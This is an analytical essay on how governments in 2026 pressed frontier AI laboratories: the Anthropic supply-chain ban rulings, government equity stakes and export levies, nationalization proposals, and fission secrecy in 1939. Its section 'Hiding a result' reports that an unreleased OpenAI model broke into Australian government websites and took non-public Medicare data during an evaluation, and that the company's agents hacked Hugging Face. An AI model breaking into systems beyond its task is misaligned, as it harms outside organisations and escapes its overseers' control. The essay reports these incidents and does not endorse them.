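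On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The law at issue in California concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military had it.

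The Washington court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude not to do certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The judges also thought the department had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's views, since it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

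The department can reasonably worry about the next model, even if Anthropic cannot change the current one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorized. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, had similarly argued that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. This worry is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it does little to justify cutting the company off from unrelated customers.

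Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington on October 13 to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case or the Supreme Court steps in, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks exclusion from all defense work, including as a subcontractor.

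### What the government got

The department got other suppliers that accepted its "all lawful uses" language, and a ruling that let it remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Claude in defense work. It did not get Claude without the two restrictions, and it failed to impose the wider boycott that Hegseth had announced. It had not asked for control over Anthropic's training and did not get it.

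The rest of the government soon resumed dealing with Anthropic. In April the company offered Mythos, its new model, for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei met senior White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. The judge in California thought these dealings were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. They also suggest that having a better model helps a company more than a united front with other AI companies does. An agency can easily replace an average supplier, but it has a strong reason to deal with one whose model can do things no other model can.

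The refusal's cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. The company told the court that the full ban would reduce its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has already cost it billions. That may be true, but the California injunction had held back much of the ban since March, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. That valuation shows that the penalty was survivable. It probably rose mainly because the models improved and sold well, so it does not prove that refusing was profitable.

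If refusing alone attracted customers and researchers, so that it was worth 2 in the original game instead of 0, a company would do best to refuse when its rival accepts. It would still do best to accept when its rival refuses, since 4 is more than 3. The stable result is that one company refuses and the other accepts, which is roughly what happened in 2026. This may suit both companies, but it keeps the government away from only one company's models.

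### Project Maven

Google had been through something similar in 2018, when it was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

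The employees won, so q was evidently large enough to outweigh a contract that was small by Google's standards. But Maven continued, and Palantir, a data analysis company keen to work with the military, took over much of it. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion.

Google's refusal lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles and argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI for national security. By then its employees had less power to stop such work; Google had fired dozens of them in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A policy that depends on staff anger can lapse when the staff changes or management fears that anger less. Refusing also looks more expensive once rivals have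 taken the business.

### Companies that ask for the government

Frontier AI companies also seek government involvement. Soon after OpenAI made its Pentagon deal, Altman said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, though he did not think that was likely. In July 2026, AI companies endorsed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Amodei has proposed oversight that includes a government veto over training. The leading companies also signed a voluntary White House accord at the end of September.

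The companies' desire for contracts explains their dealings with the Pentagon better than it explains their requests for mandatory rules. Anthropic's defense agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 0.2% of the cash the company held in June. But future contracts could be much larger, and business from contractors was also at stake, so OpenAI and xAI had good commercial reasons to accept the Pentagon's terms. Asking for mandatory rules, however, was unlikely to please an administration that, as CNA notes, favored a pro-growth approach to AI.

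Protection from competitors is a more plausible motive. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture fits audits and paperwork better than it fits Amodei's proposed veto over training, because the veto would first affect the companies at the frontier. Even so, a general slowdown could help whichever company was ahead when the slowdown started. National rules might also replace the patchwork of state laws from which OpenAI asked Washington for relief in 2025.

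Concern about safety would lead to the same requests. The two-company game also describes a race if "refuse" means slowing down and "accept" means pressing ahead. Both companies would rather slow down together than race, but each gains by pressing ahead alone. A fine of more than 1 on pressing ahead would make slowing down better for each company, whatever its rival does. So a company sincerely afraid of the race would want the government to bind everyone, as would one that only wanted to hold back its rivals.

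A sacrifice that rivals do not match is better evidence of a company's motives. Anthropic risked billions in revenue over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which makes its other safety claims more believable, although those concern different dangers. OpenAI's Pentagon deal is not comparable evidence, and calling for rules requires little sacrifice until a legislature acts. Safety concerns therefore seem to explain much of Anthropic's behavior, while OpenAI's are harder to separate from competitive motives.

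Neither company is a good candidate for a pact to keep government out of AGI research. Anthropic fought over two uses of its models and then proposed giving the government the power to stop its training runs.

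## Can a government take the proceeds without running the research?

A government that wants part of a laboratory's proceeds can tax profits, take a share of revenue, hold stock, or charge for the use of compute. All four leave the staff in place, so most of the research should continue as long as investors still expect to make money. But they differ greatly in how much money they raise and how much power they give the government over the company.

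### Four ways to collect

To collect a profits tax, a government has to know what a company earns and spends. Tax inspectors can read an AI laboratory's accounts, but they have no say over what it trains. A company can lower the tax by spending more, as AI laboratories already do on a vast scale, or by moving its intellectual property to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying that subsidiary to use it. American companies can also generally use past losses to cancel up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. A laboratory that made $10 billion after years of heavy losses might therefore pay 21% of only $2 billion, or $420 million.

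A revenue share is easier to check than a profit share because the government needs to see only the sales, and a company cannot reduce it by spending more. The company can still pay less by selling through a partner and booking only part of the price, or by bundling its AI with a product that the levy does not cover. The government gains little control over the company if a general law sets the rate, but if the payment is the price of a license, it can threaten to withhold the license.

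A government that owns shares in a company gets cash only when the company pays a dividend or the government sells its shares. It has to watch for the company reducing the value of those shares, such as by issuing cheap stock to insiders or moving valuable work to a sister company the government has no stake in. Shares normally carry votes, so owning them brings some control unless the government gives the votes up.

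Officials would assess a levy on compute by counting chips or measuring electricity use. A company could pay less by training more efficiently or renting data centers abroad, but it could not easily hide a large cluster at home. The levy would give the government no shareholder votes, but collecting it would produce a register of who runs how many chips, which is much of what the government would need to enforce a limit on training.

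### What each would take from OpenAI

In late September 2026, Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* repeats reports that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Both figures come from unnamed sources. Annual recurring revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it can be well above what a growing company has collected in any twelve months. Suppose that both figures are right, that OpenAI has no taxable profit, and, as a pure guess, that it spends $40 billion a year on compute.

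| Claim | Base | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| 21% profits tax | No taxable profit | Nothing |
| 15% revenue share | $70 billion a year | $10.5 billion a year |
| 5% equity stake | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion once, on paper |
| 10% compute levy | $40 billion a year | $4 billion a year |

The revenue share looks attractive to a treasury, but the company owes it whether or not it can afford to pay. If OpenAI made a profit of $7 billion on its $70 billion of sales, the 21% profits tax would take about $1.5 billion. The 15% revenue share would take $10.5 billion and turn the profit into a loss of $3.5 billion. The revenue share takes more than the profits tax unless profit is at least 71% of sales (0.15/0.21).

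The stake costs OpenAI no cash because the company can issue new shares, at the expense of its existing owners. But the $70 billion valuation depends mostly on expected growth. If OpenAI earned a 20% profit on its present revenue and paid all of it out, a 5% owner would receive $700 million a year, or 1% of what the stake is supposedly worth.

### The stake in Intel

The largest American experiment with government equity so far is the stake in Intel, a chipmaker that has struggled to keep up with its rivals. In August 2025, Intel announced that the government would receive 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake. The government would have no board seat and no right to inside information, and would vote with the board on most matters. It would also receive a warrant, a right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it could use only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing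 business.

The government paid for its Intel shares with $8.9 billion in federal awards that the company had already won. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, some of that money had depended on milestones such as finishing construction, and the government dropped those conditions for the $5.7 billion it paid at closing. It also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it. To get the shares, then, the government gave up some formal control over what Intel did.

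It used a good deal of informal power to get them, though. Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Eleven days later, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court documents reported by WIRED and described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. The minutes recorded that the directors found the terms unattractive, but the board approved them two days later.

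The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) puts the government's stake in Intel at $27.1 billion on December 1, 2026, down from a peak of $61.7 billion on June 30. Those figures overstate what the government could sell, because they include about 159 million shares that Intel set aside in 2025 and releases only as it receives payments for a separate secure chipmaking program. Intel released about 24 million of those shares in the first nine months of 2026. Even so, the government has made a large gain on money it had already promised to give away.

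An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the board and the Commerce Department over what he calls extortion. Intel replies that its directors did negotiate and won faster payment. The Commerce Department argues that the law behind the grants lets it make whatever transactions are necessary. A federal judge was due to hear the case on December 10.

Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 U.S. government deals involving stock or warrants since Trump returned to office, at a cost of about $30 billion. Analysts told the newspaper that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

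### A cut of chip exports

The government's attempt to take a share of revenue has gone less smoothly. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration offered to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the sales. Nvidia's finance chief said the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). The company warned shareholders that such a request could lead to lawsuits. By late August, Nvidia had received licenses but had not shipped any H20s under them, according to a filing quoted by Capital Brief.

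When Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the much more powerful H200, he first wanted half of Nvidia's profits from them, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export license applications. Meeks says the administration got around both by charging for imports instead. Taiwan makes the chips, but the export rules require independent testing in the United States before they go to China, so the government can charge a tariff when they enter the country.

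The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) sets the tariff at 25% and exempts chips for building up the American technology supply chain, so this levy on compute mostly spares American laboratories. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the government allows no such refund here. If it did, the levy would probably raise very little.

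The tariff has not raised much. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February. In the quarter ending October 25, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation there. If the tariff applied to their full sale price, the government got about $600 million. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Beijing had been restricting the imports to favor Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. A government that relies on a share of sales can lose all of that revenue when buyers, or their government, no longer want the product.

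Paisner has also sued Nvidia's directors. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, the company's lawyers say it only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations.

### Offers from the laboratories

OpenAI seems to have considered giving the government a stake before anyone forced it to. In early July 2026, news outlets reported that the company had proposed handing over a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion, to reduce political pressure in Washington. OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would give citizens, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth.

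Neither had produced an agreement by the autumn, when Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He cited the Intel deal and said he had made such transactions for the country. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about government ownership.

India's government gives local companies money and access to compute to build Indian models, and reports said it might take a small stake in one of these companies, Sarvam AI, in return. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) still described this as a possibility in July. Kalash thinks the principle matters more than the size of the stake, since any state that supplies compute could ask for equity on the same grounds. By this argument, a company that pays for its own compute, as the big American laboratories do, owes the state much less.

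### Should the public own them?

Kalash favors small public stakes under strict conditions. He wants an independent fund to hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and he would give partly public companies no protection from competition law, liability claims or safety rules. The fund could pay for public compute or worker training, or send dividends to citizens as Alaska does with its oil money. He thinks a company might agree because giving up 1%, 2% or 5% of its shares may be better for it than facing a hostile public or a breakup.

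Mike Masnick describes much the same bargain in the Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), but calls it a cut that Trump demands for not attacking the companies. He asks how the money would ever reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. The threats to Intel support his view of how such deals come about. They do not show that a fund set up by law, with the same terms for every company, would be a bad idea.

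Thierer objects even to equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships." In his R Street Institute essay, he counts them as soft nationalization and argues that officials who own part of the industry will have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A profits tax would raise nothing from a laboratory that makes no profit. Thierer could reply that such a company has no profits to share yet either, and that its investors and employees already pay tax on their gains when they sell their shares.

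Others want the government to take over the whole company. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, think the two companies may never make steady profits, because new models lose their value within months and competitors give away models that are nearly as good. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn the research side into something like a national laboratory and run the data centers like a public utility. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

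This plan deals with the case where there are no proceeds to take. It also avoids some of the usual damage from a takeover. Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let the unhappy ones leave, which would ruin a laboratory in a boom but might do less harm in a crash, when other jobs were scarce. The cost would still be very high. The half of Anthropic's commitments that falls due by 2030 comes to more than $110 billion a year, over half of the $200 billion research portfolio that they say Congress now manages. The cost could be lower than that, because they would train fewer models and a bankrupt company could escape many of its contracts. So far investors have not rejected either company, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November, three months after Schneier and Sanders wrote.

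Taking AI companies' profits would not address the concerns of anyone who sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the government should take the companies themselves and pay nothing. A fund that paid every citizen a dividend would leave the weapon in the companies' hands. Ackerman also distrusts regulation. He cites a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which he says regulators would step in only when a model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but it no longer allows requisitions. The Takings Clause requires compensation, so confiscation without payment would need a constitutional amendment or a court willing to rule that it was not a taking.

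### Owner, customer and regulator

Kalash warns that a government with shares in an AI company may be slower to investigate it, and that it cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm barriers between the roles. One might answer that the government already has a large interest in every company's success, because it taxes profits at 21%. A 5% stake adds only about 4 cents per dollar of profit (5% of the 79 cents left after tax).

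But tax revenue does not depend on which American company earns the profit. If $1 billion of profit shifts from OpenAI to an American rival that pays the same tax rate, the treasury collects as much tax as before, but its 5% claim on OpenAI's earnings that year is worth about $40 million less. The stake therefore gives the government a reason to favor one company, while the tax gives it a reason to want a healthy industry. The stake's effect is stronger because share prices reflect all expected future profits at once. A safety rule that lowered OpenAI's value by 10% would immediately cut the stake's value by $7 billion, and an administration that boasts about its gains would have to explain the loss.

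An owner can also help its company find customers. When the Commerce Department lawyer pressed Intel to accept the deal, he mentioned the benefits of having the administration on Intel's side, including with customers. A laboratory competing for government contracts with a partly government-owned OpenAI would have reason to worry that the government would favor OpenAI.

The H200 exports offer some evidence of what happens when a regulator's government collects money on the sales it approves. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau grants the licenses, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, says Kessler sent Nvidia's top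 lawyer the draft security conditions for the sales. The lawyer passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese buyers, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with US agencies at Kessler's request.

If this account is accurate, the regulated companies had remarkable influence over the rules. It is less clear that the tariff was the reason. Nvidia had lobbied for these sales for months, and Kessler said publicly that selling the chips under controls would strengthen American technology. A few hundred million dollars is also a tiny sum for the US government. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than a hundred times as much, and so would be a stronger test of the worry.

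Kalash's independent fund would remove some of the temptation, because the officials who write safety rules would no longer manage the shares. It would not change who appoints those officials. If the fund paid dividends to every citizen, voters would also have their own reason to oppose rules that made the companies less profitable.

### Would a share be enough?

Taking a bigger share of output in tax makes seizure only slightly less profitable. The patient state that taxed output at 40% gained from a seizure if more than a third of the output survived. If it taxed output at 45%, about 39% would have to survive, assuming the higher rate did not drive investors away.

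The extra money does even less to satisfy a government worried about security. If the same state expected to ruin the laboratory, the extra five points would raise the value it must put on control from 21% to 26% of a year's output, which would hardly deter a government afraid of losing a war.

In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and reports of an offer to give the government a 5% stake in the company followed within days. No one has shown that the offer changed how officials treated OpenAI's later models. The government can influence a company's leadership without owning shares. Nvidia, unlike Intel, had not given the government a stake when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with a former executive of a customer that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later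 after Trump intervened, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026).

It is harder to say whether a first share leads to a bigger one. The government has not used its Intel warrant or taken a board seat, and its stake is still 9.9%. Its cut of chip exports rose from 15% to 25%, but Nvidia got permission to sell a much better chip. The clearest growth has been in the number of companies involved. The Intel deal made money quickly, and within about a year the president was citing it as a precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked for half of the large AI companies. Half of OpenAI alone would be worth $700 billion at the valuation it hopes for.

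By offering the government a share of its proceeds, a laboratory can probably make a seizure for money less likely, at least while the government is willing to wait for the returns. The same payment is unlikely to secure the laboratory's freedom to decide what it trains or releases. Offering 5% also shows every later administration that it can negotiate how much the laboratory pays to be left alone.

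## Can researchers keep their work secret from the state?

A laboratory that cannot buy its independence might hope that the government never learns what it has built. A state will almost certainly notice a frontier AI project, but it may not know for months what the project has achieved. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because researchers who want to keep their work from foreign governments often need help from their own. The physicists who first worried about atomic bombs had this problem in the 1930s.

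### A secret patent

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If the atoms of some element released two neutrons whenever they absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would give off energy faster and faster. He applied for a patent the next year but wanted it kept secret, because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. As Szilard explained in *Reminiscences* (1968), a British patent could stay secret only if the government owned it, so he gave his to the Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949.

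The device would not have worked, and Britain's leading physicists took little interest. According to the historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), they also disliked the idea of secret science and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money. In 1935 Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, but nothing came of that either.

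Szilard feared Germany, so he did not mind giving his patent to the British navy. A researcher who wanted to shut out every government could not have protected an invention this way.

### The pact that failed

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" He called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi said that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Both Fermi and Szilard thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely outcome and Szilard by assuming it would happen.

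Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and in March he and a colleague saw the neutrons, as did Fermi's group. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* to establish who had found what, and asked the journal to delay printing them. But a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had made the same discovery and published it that month. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, and that number would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought Joliot would have to give in eventually, since the Americans could read his results while withholding their own.

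At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, but that the journals hold them back while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. In early April, Joliot replied that he would publish.

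Weart found several reasons for this in the French group's papers and recollections. Joliot believed in open science. His group wanted money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if others published first. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department were behind the pact, and the French doubted everyone would keep to it. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. The French also thought private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway, and an American press release had wrongly suggested that the main discovery was already out. Smyth gave a simpler explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, which was that one American paper had appeared before everyone had joined the pact.

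The French had never promised to keep quiet, so they broke no agreement. But the scheme needed everyone to stay silent, and one refusal did as much damage as a betrayal. Joliot's group had good reason to publish once it doubted the others, just as a company has reason to accept a government's terms when it expects its rival to. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy too, partly because of a mistake. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the experiments and concluded that the secret was out, not realizing that Szilard had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

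On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments, and official research began in both countries.

### Why it worked a year later

In 1940 American physicists kept fission research out of print. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a good material for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but the dean at Columbia took Szilard's side. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They might have caught the error if they had seen Fermi's figure. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper that turned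 out to describe the easiest route to a bomb.

That June, two physicists in California published the first step of the same route because they had not realized what it could be used for. The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just become head of a National Research Council committee on uranium papers. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks, his committee controlled what American journals published about fission.

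Weart writes that physicists did this "with no government participation". That is nearly right, but Smyth lists among the committee's members Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards and the president's committee on uranium. Still, the government had not forced anyone. In April an admiral had told Szilard that the scientists could impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

The war was the main reason for the change, since France was falling as Breit wrote his letters. Breit's plan was also better designed than Szilard's. The request came from a respected institution instead of a few refugees, a handful of editors could enforce it, and it promised authors eventual credit with the original date. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up a publication.

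AI companies have less trouble withholding results from each other than physicists did in 1939. A company that keeps a training method secret gains an advantage over its rivals, whereas Joliot would have lost one by withholding his results. This makes leaks through publication less likely than they were then, but a government can still ask the companies for their results.

### The physicists go to Washington

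The physicists spent much of 1939 trying to interest the American government in fission, and never tried to hide it. In March, Fermi explained uranium to the Navy, which asked him to keep in touch but took no action. An adviser to the Navy later telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July, the Navy told Szilard it had almost no way to pay for such research.

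Szilard then worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2. In it, they warned of a possible bomb and proposed permanent contact between the administration and the physicists (the letter is reprinted in Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning*, 2005). They asked the government to give particular attention to uranium ore, most of which came from the Belgian Congo. They also suggested that the president's contact raise money from private donors and get help from industrial laboratories with the right equipment.

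The physicists wanted the government's approval more than its money. But that October a large industrial company declined to lend Szilard about $2,000 worth of graphite, and a few days later an Army officer at the first meeting of the president's uranium committee agreed to pay for some. Because the committee then did so little, Szilard, who had worked hardest for secrecy, threatened to publish. In February 1940 he sent a journal his calculations for a graphite reactor and let the White House know that they would appear in print unless the government acted.

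The money grew slowly, from $6,000 in early 1940 to about $300,000 across sixteen projects by November 1941, according to Smyth. By then the physicists had learned that officials would also decide who could take part. In June 1940 the government dissolved a technical committee that included Szilard and Fermi, fearing embarrassment if Congress found that recent immigrants had recommended the spending.

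Anthropic's cash alone would have paid for every fission experiment done around 1939 many times over. But a frontier laboratory still needs chips that officials can restrict and electricity that a regulated utility must deliver. It also needs protection from spies, and may be unable to buy that protection. The reasons for going to the state have changed since then, but a laboratory that wanted to avoid officials altogether would have great difficulty growing.

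### Hiding a project

Bostrom thought AI research needed only a personal computer, which implied that a government might not know a project existed. In the passage that Carrigan quotes, he contrasts AI with whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software), which would need a lot of physical capital and so would be easier to monitor. Frontier AI now needs a lot of physical capital too, which makes it easier to monitor. Its largest data centers, such as xAI's Colossus 2, use several hundred megawatts. A 500-megawatt site needs as much power as roughly 400,000 average American homes, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each.

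A site that size needs permits, grid connections, construction crews and a very large order of chips from one of a few suppliers. Nearly all its electricity ends up as heat, which the operator must release outdoors. Any government can see such a site on its own territory, and some can see one elsewhere by satellite. A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about its big commitments, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

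But finding a data center doesn't reveal what runs in it. Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for research and for customers, so its electricity use would look much the same whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an existing one. The cloud company that owns the machines also knows how many of them a customer uses and for how long. To learn more than that, an outsider would need to see the laboratory's records or talk to its staff.

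Bostrom also thought that a state could identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in AGI. If he is right, hiding the machines would not be enough. Breit's censorship kept American fission results secret, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

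A small project could still escape notice if AGI turned out to need far less compute than today's models. Suppose that a training run needs 500 megawatts now and that better methods cut the requirement by two thirds every year. In five years the same run would need about 2 megawatts, which is unremarkable. But the big laboratories would have spent those five years using the better methods on much larger machines. Unless the small group found something the others had missed, it would reach AGI after they did, when the state was already dealing with AGI.

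### Hiding a result

In June 2026, an incident involving an unreleased OpenAI model accidentally tested whether a government notices what a known company's AI can do. While searching for answers during an evaluation, the model got into several Australian government websites. On June 18 it obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by email to a publicly listed address.

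OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. He also called the method unsophisticated, which raises doubt about whether the agency would have noticed a more sophisticated one.

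An AI system from OpenAI, one of the most closely watched companies in the world, entered the Australian government's computers, and the government did not know for twelve weeks. Australia has no authority over OpenAI's laboratory, and officials in Washington may have known more about the model. Still, a state that can miss an intrusion into its own website can certainly miss a good test score on a private server in another country.

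For at least the first six weeks, though, OpenAI did not know about the breach either. It found the breach only because it was reviewing old incidents after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October it had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing its records. Any of those organizations might have noticed something before OpenAI did. A laboratory that wants to keep a capable model secret has to know what the model has been doing outside the laboratory, and in 2026 OpenAI often found out months later.

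### A thousand people with a secret

People are usually the weakest point in keeping a secret. Suppose that 1,000 employees know about a breakthrough, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of disclosing it. Each then has a 99.9% chance of staying quiet for a year, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore about 63%.

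| People who know | Chance of a disclosure in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, but the table shows why group size matters so much. If AI takes over most of the research, a laboratory could make a breakthrough that only a few dozen people know about, and it would be much more likely to stay secret.

The assumption of independence is wrong because employees mostly talk when something upsets many of them at once, such as a scandal, a round of layoffs or an order they find immoral. This clustering can help the secret survive. Suppose such a crisis happens in one year out of ten and gives each of the 1,000 employees a 1% chance of talking, while in other years nobody talks. Each employee's average chance of talking is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of a disclosure in any given year is only about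 10%, and over five years it is 41% instead of 99%. The secret is fairly safe in quiet years but almost certain to come out in a crisis, when the laboratory may most want to keep it.

The first calculation is too optimistic if a spy agency is trying to learn the secret. The agency seeks out an employee who is in debt, angry or ideologically sympathetic, and that person's chance of talking may be far above 0.1%.

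A disclosure matters only if someone in government takes it seriously. In 1939, Fermi told the US Navy about uranium in person, and the Navy took no action. Officials are more alert to AI today than they were to physics then, so an employee who reported a breakthrough at a frontier laboratory would probably get a hearing. Someone making the same claim about an unknown startup might still wait a long time for one.

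### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes it illegal for some AI developers to keep certain information secret. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including models they haven't released. The office may pass incident reports on to the federal government.

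The law leaves large gaps in what companies must disclose. A critical incident generally has to involve injury, death or a catastrophic risk, so an agent reading some Medicare statistics would probably not qualify. The law also doesn't require a company to announce that its newest model can do a researcher's job, unless that ability affects its estimate of catastrophic risk.

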